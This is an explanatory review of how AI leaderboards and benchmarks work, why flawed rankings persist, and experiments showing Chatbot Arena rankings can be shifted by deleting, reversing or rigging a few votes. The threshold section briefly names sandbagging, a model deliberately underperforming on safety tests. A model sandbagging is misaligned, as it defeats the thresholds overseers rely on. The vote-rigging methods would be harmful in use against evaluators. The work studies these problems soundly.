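# Why flawed AI leaderboards stay in use, and how benchmark scores enter safety thresholds

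## How leaderboards rank models and what a threshold is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on one or more benchmarks, or by users' votes. The practice dates from the late 1980s. AI had fallen short of expectations for years, and the US defence research agency DARPA began to steer funding towards narrow problems with public data and a held-back test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), which recounts this history, lists four parts of a benchmark: the problem, the data, the metric and the public leaderboard.

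Rankings of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now used well beyond research. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems writes in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that chief executives quote their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The paper also reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that focus on problems with benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later.

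Why do developers, buyers, investors and journalists keep citing a ranking after researchers have published its faults? And what happens when a decision depends on a score of this kind, for example whether a company must add safeguards before it releases a model? One possible answer to the first question is that flawed tests can still be useful. Hardt seems to hold a similar view. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

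### From tasks to a score

To score a model, an evaluator needs tasks, a reference answer for each task, a metric that grades the output, and a harness, which is the software that runs the model on a benchmark, including the prompts, tools, limits and scoring code. Even harness settings that look minor are part of the test. For *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) wanted scores comparable with a popular leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. To get them, they had to use a different number of worked examples before each question on three multiple-choice tests, with five for MMLU, ten for HellaSwag and twenty-five for ARC.

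The same model can get a different score if an evaluator leaves out the worked examples, or uses code that marks "12.0" wrong because the key has "12". Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, complain that results are hard to compare because public benchmarks come with their own scoring rules and ad hoc scripts. They are promoting their own testing platform, so they have an interest in saying this, but the surveys that Eriksson and colleagues summarise contain the same complaint.

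On most question-and-answer benchmarks the score is simply the share of tasks that the model gets right. That share is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests thinking of the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the test's makers could have written. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. For an accuracy s on n independent tasks, the standard error is

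SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and a 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side. Take a model that solves 400 of 500 tasks, or 80%. Its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), about 0.018, so the 95% margin is about 3.5 points and the interval goes from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks.

Both scores in a comparison are noisy. If two models each score about 80% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 5 points. The margin is smaller if both models take the same 500 tasks, because models tend to fail on the same hard ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, it falls to about 3.5 points.

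Related questions, by contrast, increase the standard error. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has many questions on each passage, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of them. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was about three times as large. Makers of question-and-answer leaderboards have often left out error bars. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing models, re-analysed one public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

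### From scores or votes to a ranking

A static leaderboard scores models on a fixed set of test questions or tasks and ranks them by score. These tests are cheap to run, and anyone with the questions can repeat them, which is partly why they remain the most common kind.

An arena leaderboard ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous model answers, without an answer key. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes it from the operators' side. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two models, picked by the platform, side by side. The visitor can keep chatting before voting that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a voter cannot simply reward a famous brand, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes.

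The site turns these votes into one rating R per model. The ratings are meant to predict votes, by this formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The expected win rate depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives odds of about 10 to 1. Leads near the top of a leaderboard can be far smaller. With a 20-point lead, the exponent is −0.05, 10^(−0.05) is about 0.891, and 1/1.891 is about 0.529, so the higher-ranked model wins about 53% of votes, with ties split evenly. Even 1,000 direct votes between the two models would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is not quite precise enough to distinguish 53% from 50%.

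The site first calculated ratings with Elo, the chess system, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game, so recent games count for more. This suits chess players, whose skill can change. Most language models on the site, however, are fixed versions, and the operator has the full record of votes. For these reasons, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the research organisation then running the site, announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model. This method finds the one set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable, whatever order they came in.

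Bradley-Terry can rank two models that voters have never compared directly. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%. Each result gives odds of 1.5 to 1. Bradley-Terry multiplies these to get 2.25 to 1, which predicts that A will beat C in 69% of votes. If voters actually prefer C to A, no set of ratings can reproduce all three results, so the fitted ratings only approximate them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two further assumptions, that the sampling of battles is unbiased and that a chain of battles connects every model to every other. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue that Arena's single global ranking averages over groups of voters who disagree with each other, especially across languages.

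Next to each model's rank, Arena publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. People who quote only the rank leave out this uncertainty. For example, if A has a rating of 1450, B 1445 and C 1430, each give or take 6 points, then A and B could each be first or second, while C is third.

A composite index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model; the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is an example. The simplest method is to average the scores, but the ranking can depend on how they are weighted. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and model B scores 70 and 78. With equal weights, A leads by 75 to 74. If coding gets 60% of the weight, B leads by 74.8 to 72. The choice of tests can also affect the ranking, which *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) examined by ranking models on different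 combinations of tasks from SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests. More elaborate indices estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so they can place models that did not all take the same tests on one scale.

### What can be wrong with a ranking

The simplest fault in a benchmark is an answer key with errors. If 25 of the answers in the key to a 500-question test are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, so any model that scores 97% must have given some of the same wrong answers.

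Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 questions are posted with their answers on a web forum that a developer has scraped. A model that can solve 70% of such questions without having seen them would get all 50 right and score 73%. This can happen without anyone cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) also lists paraphrased questions and datasets that other people have derived from the benchmark as forms of contamination, so searching the training data for exact copies is not enough.

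Training on the test task means preparing a model for the kind of task a benchmark contains, without using its actual questions. If two models know the same chemistry but one has practised on thousands of four-option questions from other exams, that model will score higher on a four-option chemistry test because it is better at the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who named the practice, object that it spoils comparisons between models, though they do not regard it as malpractice. Comparisons suffer, they argue, because developers do different amounts of it and outsiders mostly cannot see how much.

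Private testing is running unreleased model variants on a leaderboard without publishing every result. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. By luck alone, the highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, and the developer can publish that one. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers test several anonymous variants and see the results privately. Arena also marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. Those votes should correct for luck, but the developer still benefits from having tried ten styles of answer and kept the one voters liked best.

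A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer separate them. If five models score between 96% and 98% on 500 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so their order means very little. MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits that was once widely used to evaluate new methods, is an extreme case. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models now reach about 99.87% on it. Saturation also makes other faults worse. If errors in the answer key would limit a model that answered every question correctly to 95%, the ranking at the top depends partly on which models reproduce those errors.

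The last fault, poor construct validity, is harder to see in the scores. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test labeled "medical reasoning" might consist of exam questions that supply every relevant fact. A model could score 90% on it and still fail to ask a patient which drugs they take. This can happen even when the answer key is right and the training data is clean, because the error is in what the score is taken to show. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat validity as a property of an interpretation, which needs its own supporting evidence. The medical score may be good evidence of how well the model answers exam questions but poor evidence that a hospital can rely on it.

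### Thresholds, and the tests behind them

A leaderboard puts models in order. A threshold is a line, and something happens when a model crosses it.

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which a developer or law requires extra safeguards or scrutiny. An invented example is "the model can give a novice substantial help in building a biological weapon". A compute threshold is a legal or policy trigger based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A common estimate of that amount, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use, is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that makes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A regulator who has those two figures can calculate the total without testing the model, so errors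 in a benchmark's answer key can't affect it. But computation is only a rough proxy for ability, and two models with the same total can differ a good deal in what they can do.

To apply a capability threshold, somebody has to test the model. One common method is a rule-out test, where people treat a low score as evidence that the model is below the threshold. Suppose a company writes 100 questions about laboratory work and decides that a model scoring under 50% needs no extra safeguards. Its model scores 42%. The formula for accuracy scores gives a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the interval runs from about 32% to 52%, which includes the 50% cutoff.

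When a test is used to rule out a capability, the dangerous error is a score that is too low. Contamination, which inflates scores and is a concern on leaderboards, would at least err towards caution. A score can be too low because the prompt is clumsy, the harness lacks tools that a real user would have, or the answer key marks correct answers wrong. Developers can also make a model underperform on purpose, which Eriksson and colleagues list as sandbagging. Saturation causes a different problem, because once models score near the top, the test can no longer rule anything out, and the company has to find a harder one or argue from other evidence.

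The tests behind such decisions don't have to be public. Outsiders can look up a score on a public leaderboard, and the leaderboard's rules nominally apply to every entrant. A developer runs internal tests in its own harness. It can use secret questions and a version of the model that the public never gets, such as one without safety training, and it decides how much of the result to publish.

Some scores are only partly public. A developer can run a public benchmark in its own harness and report the score in a launch announcement, so the questions are public but the company does the measuring. In Arena's anonymous previews, the public votes but the result is private. Unpublished questions are much less likely to end up in training data. But Wohnig and colleagues point out that secrecy gives whoever holds the questions sole control of access, updates and scoring, and for an internal test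 the holder is the model's developer.

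## Formal and social theories of why a flawed ranking persists

Many developers keep reporting benchmarks they distrust. In 2026, several groups of economists and computer scientists used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out what leaderboards reward. Their main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, at which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. A competition can settle at such an equilibrium, but without one, some player always has a reason to change its choice.

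### A race with no resting point

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat a leaderboard as a game in two stages. The leaderboard's designer moves first and fixes the evaluation protocol. The developers see the protocol and then all choose at once how much work to put into that particular benchmark. Each model has an underlying quality θ, which the developers know and the designer doesn't. The benchmark-specific work e raises a model's score but not its θ, so it corresponds to training on the test task. Developer i's payoff is

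U_i = R_rank(i) − c(e_i)

where R_rank(i) is the reward for the place its model ends up in and c(e_i) is the cost of the work. The score itself is v(θ_i, Δ + e_i). Here Δ is an amount of benchmark-specific training that the designer can give every model before the test, and on an ordinary leaderboard it is zero.

In this game, a developer benefits from a higher score only if it changes the ranking. A developer that spends money to raise its model's score from 80% to 85% gets no return if the model stays in third place, but an extra tenth of a point can be worth a lot if it moves the model from second place to first.

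In an example with invented numbers, developer A's model starts with a score of 80 and developer B's with 78. First place is worth 10 and second place nothing, and each added point costs 1. Scores rise only in whole points, and a developer must beat its rival's score to take the lead. The moves are best read as changes of plan, in which each developer revises its total spending in reply to the other and pays only for its final total.

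| Move | A's score | B's score | Mover's total cost | Mover's profit if it stays first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B goes to 81 | 80 | 81 | 3 | 7 |
| A goes to 82 | 82 | 81 | 2 | 8 |
| B goes to 83 | 82 | 83 | 5 | 5 |
| A goes to 84 | 84 | 83 | 4 | 6 |
| B goes to 85 | 84 | 85 | 7 | 3 |
| A goes to 86 | 86 | 85 | 6 | 4 |
| B goes to 87 | 86 | 87 | 9 | 1 |
| A goes to 88 | 88 | 87 | 8 | 2 |

B would now have to reach 89, which means paying 11 to win 10, so it withdraws and goes back to 78. That leaves A paying for 8 points it no longer needs. A drops back to 80 and holds first place for free, at which point B can take the lead again for 3, and the whole sequence restarts. (Chen and colleagues break ties in favour of the better model. Under that rule A only has to match B each time, so the climb stops at 87, but it restarts in the same way.)

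The general result compares two quantities for each pair of neighbours in the ranking: what it would cost the lower model to just overtake the higher one, and how much more the higher place pays. An equilibrium exists if

c(cost-minimising effort to overtake rank r − 1) ≥ R_(r−1) − R_r

for every rank r from second place down. At that equilibrium nobody does any benchmark-specific work and the leaderboard ranks the models by θ. If the condition fails for even one pair, there is no equilibrium. In the illustration it fails, because overtaking costs B 3 and gains it 10. If each point cost 4 instead of 1, B would have to pay 12 and would stay at 78.

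In the paper's abstract, Chen and colleagues go further and claim that current benchmarks have no equilibrium. This follows from the theorem only if at least one place on real leaderboards is worth more than the effort of taking it. As evidence about the effort, they trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They estimate that 18 extra training steps would be enough for one model to overtake its neighbour. They have no figure for what a place is worth, so the claim is an inference, though a plausible one given how little training is needed to overtake. In two passages, they also attribute the missing equilibrium to "flat" or "small" reward gaps. This reverses the theorem, in which large gaps prevent an equilibrium.

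The proof that there is "no equilibrium" covers only equilibria in which each developer picks one definite amount of work. If the developers can randomise, and fractions of a point are allowed, the illustration does have an equilibrium. Each developer leaves its model alone with probability 0.2 and otherwise aims for a score picked uniformly at random between 80 and 88. Any score in that range then gives A an expected profit of 2 and B an expected profit of 0, so neither can improve by changing its plan. B's model, the worse one, finishes first 48% of the time, so the ranking is almost no help in telling which model is better. Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking must be in the right order, apart from ties, if the competition settles on definite choices, but this result doesn't carry over to randomised play.

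The remedy in this game is tune-before-test, in which the designer trains every submitted model on the same benchmark-specific data before scoring it. This shrinks the head start of developers who prepared more. Further preparation also takes more effort for the same gain, because practice has diminishing returns and every model has already had the easy gains. The designer is rewarded only if the entire order is right and pays for tuning each model, so it picks the smallest amount of tuning, Δ, at which no developer finds it worthwhile to overtake another. The developers then do no extra preparation, and the ranking by θ is restored. Earlier experiments found that such tuning makes rankings agree better across benchmarks.

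On the Winogrande curves, tuning every model for 3,000 steps raised the smallest effort needed to overtake another model from 18 steps to 384,668. The second number shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from extending fitted curves to more than a hundred times the length of the plotted training runs, which stop at 3,000 steps.

The proof depends most on the assumption that the extra work a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises. The Qwen2.5 curves fit this assumption when model size is used as a proxy for quality, but they cover only one family of models. Leaked answers would probably violate it, since a weak model that has memorised them can reach a near-perfect score with about as little work as a strong one. In the game, scores also have no noise, and every developer knows how good its rivals' models are. The designer must also be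 able to train the models, which for closed models requires the developer's cooperation.

### Weaker entrants and bigger prizes

In the game above, the only thing a developer can buy is benchmark-specific work. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, add a second option. Their contestants divide their time between creative effort a, such as designing a new method, and mechanistic effort b, such as trying thousands of settings until one scores well. Only the first is of any lasting use to the contest's host, who can see the score but not how the contestant got it. The expected score is

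μ = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b)

where θ is now the contestant's own ability. More able people get more out of an hour of creative work, whereas an hour of mechanistic work gives everybody the same. A contestant's payoff is the prize, plus the score itself (a stand-in for career benefits), minus the cost of the total effort.

Suppose an hour of trying settings adds 1 point to any contestant's score, while an hour of original work adds 3 points for a strong contestant and half a point for a weak one. When a prize makes extra hours worthwhile, the weak contestant will spend them trying settings.

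The paper defines benchmark hacking as doing more mechanistic work than one would without prizes, but no more creative work. In equilibrium, contestants hack if and only if their ability is below a certain threshold. This result depends partly on the definition. Contestants in a middle band of ability also do more mechanistic work than they would without prizes, and they don't count as hacking only because they do more creative work too. So the result doesn't show that strong contestants avoid exploiting the benchmark's quirks.

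In Qiu and colleagues' model, fewer contestants hack when the gaps between prizes for neighbouring ranks are larger. In Chen and colleagues' model, by contrast, a large gap starts the race. Both results can hold because the models' assumptions differ in two ways. Qiu and colleagues assume that extra money can buy real quality. They also assume that scores are noisy and ability is private, so a little more effort slightly raises the odds of a prize but never guarantees a higher rank. This gradual effect is a large part of why their game has an equilibrium.

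The game that better describes an AI company's situation may depend on the time scale. In the last few weeks before a launch, a company can probably do little to improve its ranking except tune its model to the benchmark. Over a year, it can train a better model. Steep rewards could easily encourage both tuning and training, and neither paper tests their combined effect.

Qiu and colleagues compare their predictions with 26 prize contests held between 2010 and 2020 on Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset, and report that the data support them. Their measurements are loose. Nobody can observe the two kinds of effort directly, so they treat a steady rise in a contestant's scores as a sign of creative work and erratic scores as a sign of trial and error, but patient tuning could also produce a steady rise. They measure ability by the upvotes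 contestants get for code they share. The contestants are also individuals competing for cash, often against a thousand or more others, which is quite different from competition among a handful of companies with billions in revenue.

### Extra copies and similar models in arenas

A developer can exploit the noise in an arena leaderboard by entering near-copies of the same model, even though the arena has no answer key to prepare for. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* under conditions that favour the arena. They assume voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, so the ranking would be correct with unlimited votes.

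Their main mechanism is a "lottery ticket" effect. As with private testing, more entries give a developer more chances of a lucky score, though here every entry is public. If two developers have equally good models, each has an even chance of first place. If one enters a second copy, it owns two of the three equally good entries, so its chance rises to two in three. If its rival then does the same, the odds are even again, with four entries on the board instead of two. Neither developer has gained anything, but withdrawing a copy alone would cut its chance to one in three, so neither would want to do it.

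A copy also changes the competition each other model faces, which can help or hurt the developer's original entry. Hays and colleagues prove that this second effect is small when each pair of models gets many votes. Copying therefore helps the developer when a model has a real but uncertain chance of winning. That seems to be common on Arena. When they wrote, the first-ranked model beat the 20th-ranked one in only 58% of votes, a gap of about 56 Arena rating points.

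The developers in this game want the overall top spot, but they also get some reward for leading any category that buyers look at, such as models with public weights or models below a certain price. This explains why companies enter models that have no chance of coming first overall.

Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models. Where the votes contradict that ranking, the site gives all the models involved the lowest of their scores, so a copy that scored high by luck drops to the score of the unlucky one. The most a developer can then gain by entering copies shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes halve it.

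Developers can also converge on each other's models. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, study users who choose a model task by task and don't always choose well. The chance that a user picks model m for a task is

p_m = exp(v_m/β) / Σ exp(v/β)

where v_m is the value of the model's answer, the sum runs over all the models, and β measures how careless the choice is. Developers want the highest average win rate, and users want the most value from the answers they pick.

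The ranking can reward a newcomer for choosing the option that is worse for users, as an example with β = 1 shows. An existing model is worth 3 on coding and 1 on writing, and a newcomer has 5 points of quality to divide between the two tasks. The newcomer's win rate is highest, at 62%, with 3.5 on coding and 1.5 on writing, which makes it a slightly better copy of the existing model. If it specialises, with 1 on coding and 4 on writing, it wins only 54% of choices on average. But users would get a total value of 6.6 over the two tasks with the specialist available and only 4.6 with the near-copy.

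Donahue and Raghavan suggest multiplying each win by the value of the winning answer. In the illustration, the specialist would then score 3.9 and the near-copy 3.1. The arena would have to ask voters how good the winning answer was, perhaps with a star rating, as well as which answer they preferred. The argument also depends on users switching between models, because someone who uses one model for everything has no use for a specialist that is bad at coding.

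Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) reach a milder conclusion in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* because they allow developers to differ in what they are good at. In their game, each developer divides its spending among several capabilities, and its "production function" turns that spending into performance. A developer's payoff is its average chance of beating each rival, weighted by category, minus what it spent. Developers with similar production functions end up with similar models. If one is much better at producing coding ability and another at writing ability, both can do best by building on their own strengths. In one example, each developer gets four times as much from spending on its strong capability as the other developer would, and in equilibrium neither spends anything on its weak one.

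But developers with different strengths don't always build different models. In another example, two developers with very different production functions build models with almost the same profile of strengths, because both are aiming at the same category weights. Whoever sets a leaderboard's weights can therefore influence what companies build.

Raman and colleagues look at Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. After removing each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, they find little sign of one profile that all developers share. Some differences persist, such as Cohere's models doing better in creative writing than their overall strength would suggest. Overall ratings have converged, though. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. Raman and colleagues don't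 claim that leaderboards caused any of this, and they warn that users may not notice a difference in rating profiles.

If this crowding also makes neighbouring models easier to overtake, it strengthens the other two mechanisms. Chen and colleagues' condition becomes harder to satisfy, and more models have the uncertain chance of first place that makes entering a copy worthwhile. The incentive to exploit the benchmark's faults can then grow even if the faults themselves don't change.

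### Why nobody leaves first

These games mostly model what developers do on a leaderboard they have joined, so they explain why the ranking goes wrong better than why a developer keeps reporting it. A smaller game, again with invented numbers, is enough to explain the reporting. Two developers each decide whether to report a flawed benchmark. Buyers' attention is worth 10 in total, and preparing for the benchmark reduces a developer's payoff by 2. If both developers report, or neither does, they share the attention equally. If only one reports, it gets 8 and the other gets 2.

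| | B reports | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 2 |
| **A leaves** | A gets 2, B gets 6 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B reports, A gets 3 by reporting and 2 by leaving. If B leaves, A gets 6 by reporting and 5 by leaving. So A reports whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both get 3, although both would get 5 if neither reported. Both report as long as buyers hold a missing score against a developer, even if nobody believes the benchmark is any good.

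If its rival reports scores, a developer does better by leaving the leaderboard only if it keeps more than 3 of the 10 units of attention. It might keep that much if its customers run their own trials, or if customers take a missing score as a sign of integrity rather than a sign that the company has something to hide.

The result also depends on how much a developer gains by being the only one reporting. A ranking with one entrant gives buyers nothing to compare. Suppose a lone reporter attracts only 6, while the developer that left still gets 2 and some buyers put off their purchase. The lone reporter then makes 4 after costs, less than the 5 it would get if both had left. Both staying and both leaving are now stable. In this version the developers need only a way to leave at the same time, and a credible public announcement might be enough. In the original version an announcement would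 fail, because each developer would gain by breaking its word.

The models above show that a given motive would be enough to produce a race, a crowd of near-copies or a benchmark that nobody abandons, but they don't measure how strong that motive is in practice. The size of the reward is an assumption in these models. Checking whether rewards rise as steeply with rank as assumed would require data on sales, investment and usage.

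### Rankings that people distrust and still follow

Sociologists described a similar pattern before large language models existed. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the annual ranking by the magazine U.S. News. Many deans and administrators thought the ranking was a poor measure, but they adapted to it because applicants, donors and employers used it. Schools moved money towards things that counted in the formula and changed how staff did their jobs. Some gamed the numbers, for instance by steering applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes that the ranking did not count at the time.

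Espeland and Sauder also describe how a ranking can be self-fulfilling. Part of a law school's rank came from a survey of its reputation, and respondents who knew little about a school could fall back on its earlier rank. Years of rankings had therefore helped to form the opinions that the next ranking measured. The payoff table leaves out this feedback because it treats buyers' attention as fixed from outside. The same could happen with AI models if buyers try only highly ranked ones and so never learn that a lower-ranked one would have suited them better. But law school ranks moved slowly, once a year, whereas the top of an AI leaderboard can change within weeks, so reputations may not have time to become established in the same way.

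In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that AI benchmarking fits the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice. Young used the term for harm that arises when many people follow accepted rules and pursue reasonable aims, even if no one does anything plainly wrong. Branford and Kraft say that most of the researchers involved aren't to blame, and that the practice grew out of many small decisions, each defensible on its own.

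One of their examples is training data. Several popular question-answering benchmarks contain more questions about Western places than about the rest of the world. Data about other regions costs money to collect and clean, and adding it won't raise a model's score on such a benchmark, so leaving it out is an ordinary budget decision. When many teams leave it out, their models share the same gaps in knowledge but still score as accurate, because the benchmark has those gaps too.

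Another example is RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that tests whether a model produces hateful or abusive text. It relies on Perspective API, an automatic scoring service. According to Branford and Kraft, this combination became the accepted standard for measuring toxicity despite known limits and biases, and later became part of larger test suites. Researchers have reason to keep using it, because a new method scored on a different test can't be compared with earlier methods, and a reviewer may well ask for the standard result.

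Individual researchers can refuse to use benchmarks, but Branford and Kraft think they would be penalized for it. The field gives recognition based on benchmark results, so even good work that ignores them can seem irrelevant. Colleagues impose this penalty, whereas in the payoff table buyers punish the developer that leaves. Colleagues do so partly because they have no other shared way to tell whether the work is an advance.

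The formal models also assume that developers differ only in their models' quality or their production functions, whereas Branford and Kraft argue that well-funded companies are better placed to turn a good score into products and publicity, and can influence which benchmarks the field adopts. Small laboratories mostly have to accept the existing tests. Branford and Kraft conclude that large companies bear more of the responsibility for change, but expect that it will take collective pressure to make them act. The payoff table is consistent with this in one respect. A famous company that stopped reporting would probably keep more than 2 units of attention, since buyers will try its models anyway. Leaving would therefore be easier for it than for anyone else, though it may also gain the most from staying.

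The evidence for this comes from cases and earlier literature, and it doesn't isolate one cause from another. Branford and Kraft call several of the harms "oppression". Whether that is the right word is a question of political philosophy, and the explanation of why benchmarks persist doesn't depend on the answer.

The second part of that explanation is that people keep using benchmarks because there is so far no better alternative. This is compatible with the payoff table, but the two lead to different expectations about reform. If the lack of an alternative is the main cause, a clearly better test should quickly replace a flawed one. If the main cause is that no developer gains by leaving first, the flawed test could stay in use alongside the better one for as long as rivals and buyers still look at it.

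## Experiments on how easily rankings move and how much of them holds

The game models in the last section assume that a developer can move up a place with manageable effort. Several research groups have tested how little it takes, most of them by changing a small part of the data behind a real leaderboard and recalculating the ranking.

### Deleting a handful of votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues searched 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena for a small deletion that would change the model at the top of the leaderboard. Deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, swapped the top two models, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

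Huang and colleagues estimate, for each vote, how much the gap between two models would change without it. They then delete the votes with the largest estimated effect and fit the Bradley-Terry ratings again. Nobody can test every possible deletion, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs alone. The refit confirmed every change they report, but the search may have missed a smaller set of votes whose deletion would have the same result.

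Both decisive votes were upsets in which one of the GPT-4 versions lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley-Terry fit, more surprising votes have more influence on the ratings. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a loss lowers its rating with a weight of 0.95 and a win raises it with a weight of only 0.05, so one loss offsets 19 wins. That can change the ranking when the model's nearest rival has almost the same rating.

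The same search on other data gave these results:

| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
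| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Basketball rankings are also fragile, even though game results involve no careless voters, so the problem isn't peculiar to crowds or to AI. It seems to come mostly from small gaps between the top competitors. MT-bench, the most robust dataset here, has 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why its ranking was harder to change. But it also compares only six models, so its top two may have been further apart.

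*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) tests adding and reversing votes as well as deleting them. On the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, three reversals or nine additions changed the leader. Changing it by deletion took five votes, compared with two in Huang and colleagues' search, and on WebDev Arena it took 179 compared with 18. Both searches are approximate, so the exact counts are rough, but the share of votes is small in both.

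A stricter test also requires that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlap after the order changes. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. On the Chatbot Arena data, the number of deletions needed at the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place rose from 2 to 19, which is still only 0.03% of the votes.

The order as a whole is much harder to disturb. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1. After 30 reversals, chosen to do as much damage as possible, tau was still about 0.985. The 64 models form 2,016 pairs, so only about 15 pairs had changed order. Thirty random changes had almost no effect. This looks more like evidence that most of the ranking is stable, at least against a few dozen bad votes, though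 Oyarhoseini and colleagues count it as further evidence that leaderboards aren't robust.

Removing a whole model has a larger effect. Taking out the most influential model, along with its 6.2% of the votes, changed the rank of 28 others and moved one of them by ten places.

### Rigging votes and entering extra models

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulates an outsider who casts votes to promote one model. The simulation uses about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Waiting for the target model to appear and voting for it each time is slow, because the site has over 190 models and only about 1% of battles involve the target.

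Voting in every battle is more efficient. If the target model ranks just below a rival, the attacker votes against the rival whenever it appears. When two unrelated models appear, the attacker can still help the target, because the rival's rating depends partly on its past wins. If the rival has often beaten one of the two models, a vote against that model makes those wins count for less.

When the attacker knew the model names and cast 20,000 rigged votes, voting only in battles that included the target model raised it by about 4 places on average, and voting in every battle raised it by about 10. Voting in every battle still raised the target five or six places when it never appeared in a battle itself. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place. According to the paper's abstract, hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking,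 but the main tests use 20,000. The targets were also mostly small models far from the top, and in several tests the target started in 92nd place, so the results are little evidence of how hard it is to rig first place.

On the real site, the attacker must first work out which models wrote the two answers. Min and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from 25 models, and it identified the right model about 79% of the time on prompts it had not seen. In a more realistic simulation with the same 25 models and about 23,000 votes, an attacker with access to past votes gained about five places on average, compared with about three for an attacker who could see only the public ratings.

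They also tested defences. One was to discard any vote in which a clear favourite lost, which cut the attacker's gain from nine or ten places to six or seven. But honest voters also produce upsets, so a site that used this filter would discard some real evidence that its ranking is wrong.

A developer can also raise a target model's ranking by entering copies of a third model that the target beats easily and the target's rival does not. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategic nomination. The copying that Hays and colleagues analysed did not involve a third model of this kind.

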